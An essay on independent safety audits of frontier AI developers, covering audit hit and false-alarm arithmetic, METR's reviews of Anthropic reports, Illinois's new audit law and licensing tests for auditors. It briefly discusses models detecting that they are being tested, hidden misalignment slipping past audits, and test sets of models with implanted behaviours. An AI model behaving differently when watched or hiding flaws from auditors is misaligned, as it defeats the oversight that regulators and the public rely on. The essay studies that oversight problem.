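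A reviewer who works from a company's report can find weak arguments in it, but can't easily find a fault that the company overlooked. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims, based partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. An expert can point out that a clean record means little if the earlier audits could have missed such a problem, but would have to examine the models to find out whether they did.

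The hit rate matters here as much as the false-alarm rate does elsewhere. Suppose again that 1 model in 100 is flawed and that 10% of sound models set off a false alarm. If an audit catches 80% of flaws, a model that passes has about a 0.2% chance of being flawed. If it catches only 20%, the chance is about 0.9%, barely below the 1% chance before the audit. In a March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly about the hit rate. Models may detect that they are being tested, and METR questioned how sensitive Anthropic's assessment could be if they did.

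Even when reviewers have more access, the evidence can be hard for them to interpret and hard for readers to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a different question, how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, and METR's staff had much more access. They found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers could see METR's main conclusions but couldn't check most of the reasoning, so they had to rely on METR's reputation.

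### What should qualify an auditor

Illinois will soon require large developers of the most advanced AI models to hire independent safety auditors. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require such audits. The Act takes effect in January 2027. Annual audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets the law's definition of a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

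The law gives auditors better access than Jurkovic and colleagues had. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents they publish under the Act. Developers may still impose security and confidentiality rules.

The law is less specific about auditors' qualifications. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says auditors check whether the developer complies with the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. Latham & Watkins say this competence includes experience employing or contracting people, so a firm can apparently qualify at least partly through its staff. Opponents of the bill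 objected that there are no nationally recognized standards for AI audits.

Checking compliance is a reasonable job for auditors, and they can probably learn to do it well because they compare documents with fixed requirements, see similar questions every year and can ask colleagues to repeat the check. Finding a model's hidden behaviour is a different skill, much as noticing fraud differs from checking compliance in financial auditing. A company with a misaligned model could pass its compliance audit if it followed its published safety framework but the framework's tests missed the problem.

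If serious flaws are rare, a firm that never finds any can usually still audit several developers without a scandal. The public may not notice the difference between such a firm and a competent one, because people tend to take a record without scandals as evidence that a firm can recognize a safe model.

Regulators could test auditors' skill before licensing them by asking them to examine a mix of sound models and models with implanted behaviours. The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose an auditor examines 20 flawed models and 20 sound ones, catches 16 of the flawed ones and raises 2 false alarms. These rates match those of the first auditor in the table, but the true hit rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, and the false-alarm rate from 3% to 30%.

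The range for the false-alarm rate matters more when flaws are rare. With a hit rate of 80% and one flawed model in 100, between 3% and 21% of the auditor's alarms would be right. Measuring a false-alarm rate of about 10% to within five percentage points would take around 140 sound models, and the auditor would have to investigate each one as carefully as if it might be flawed.
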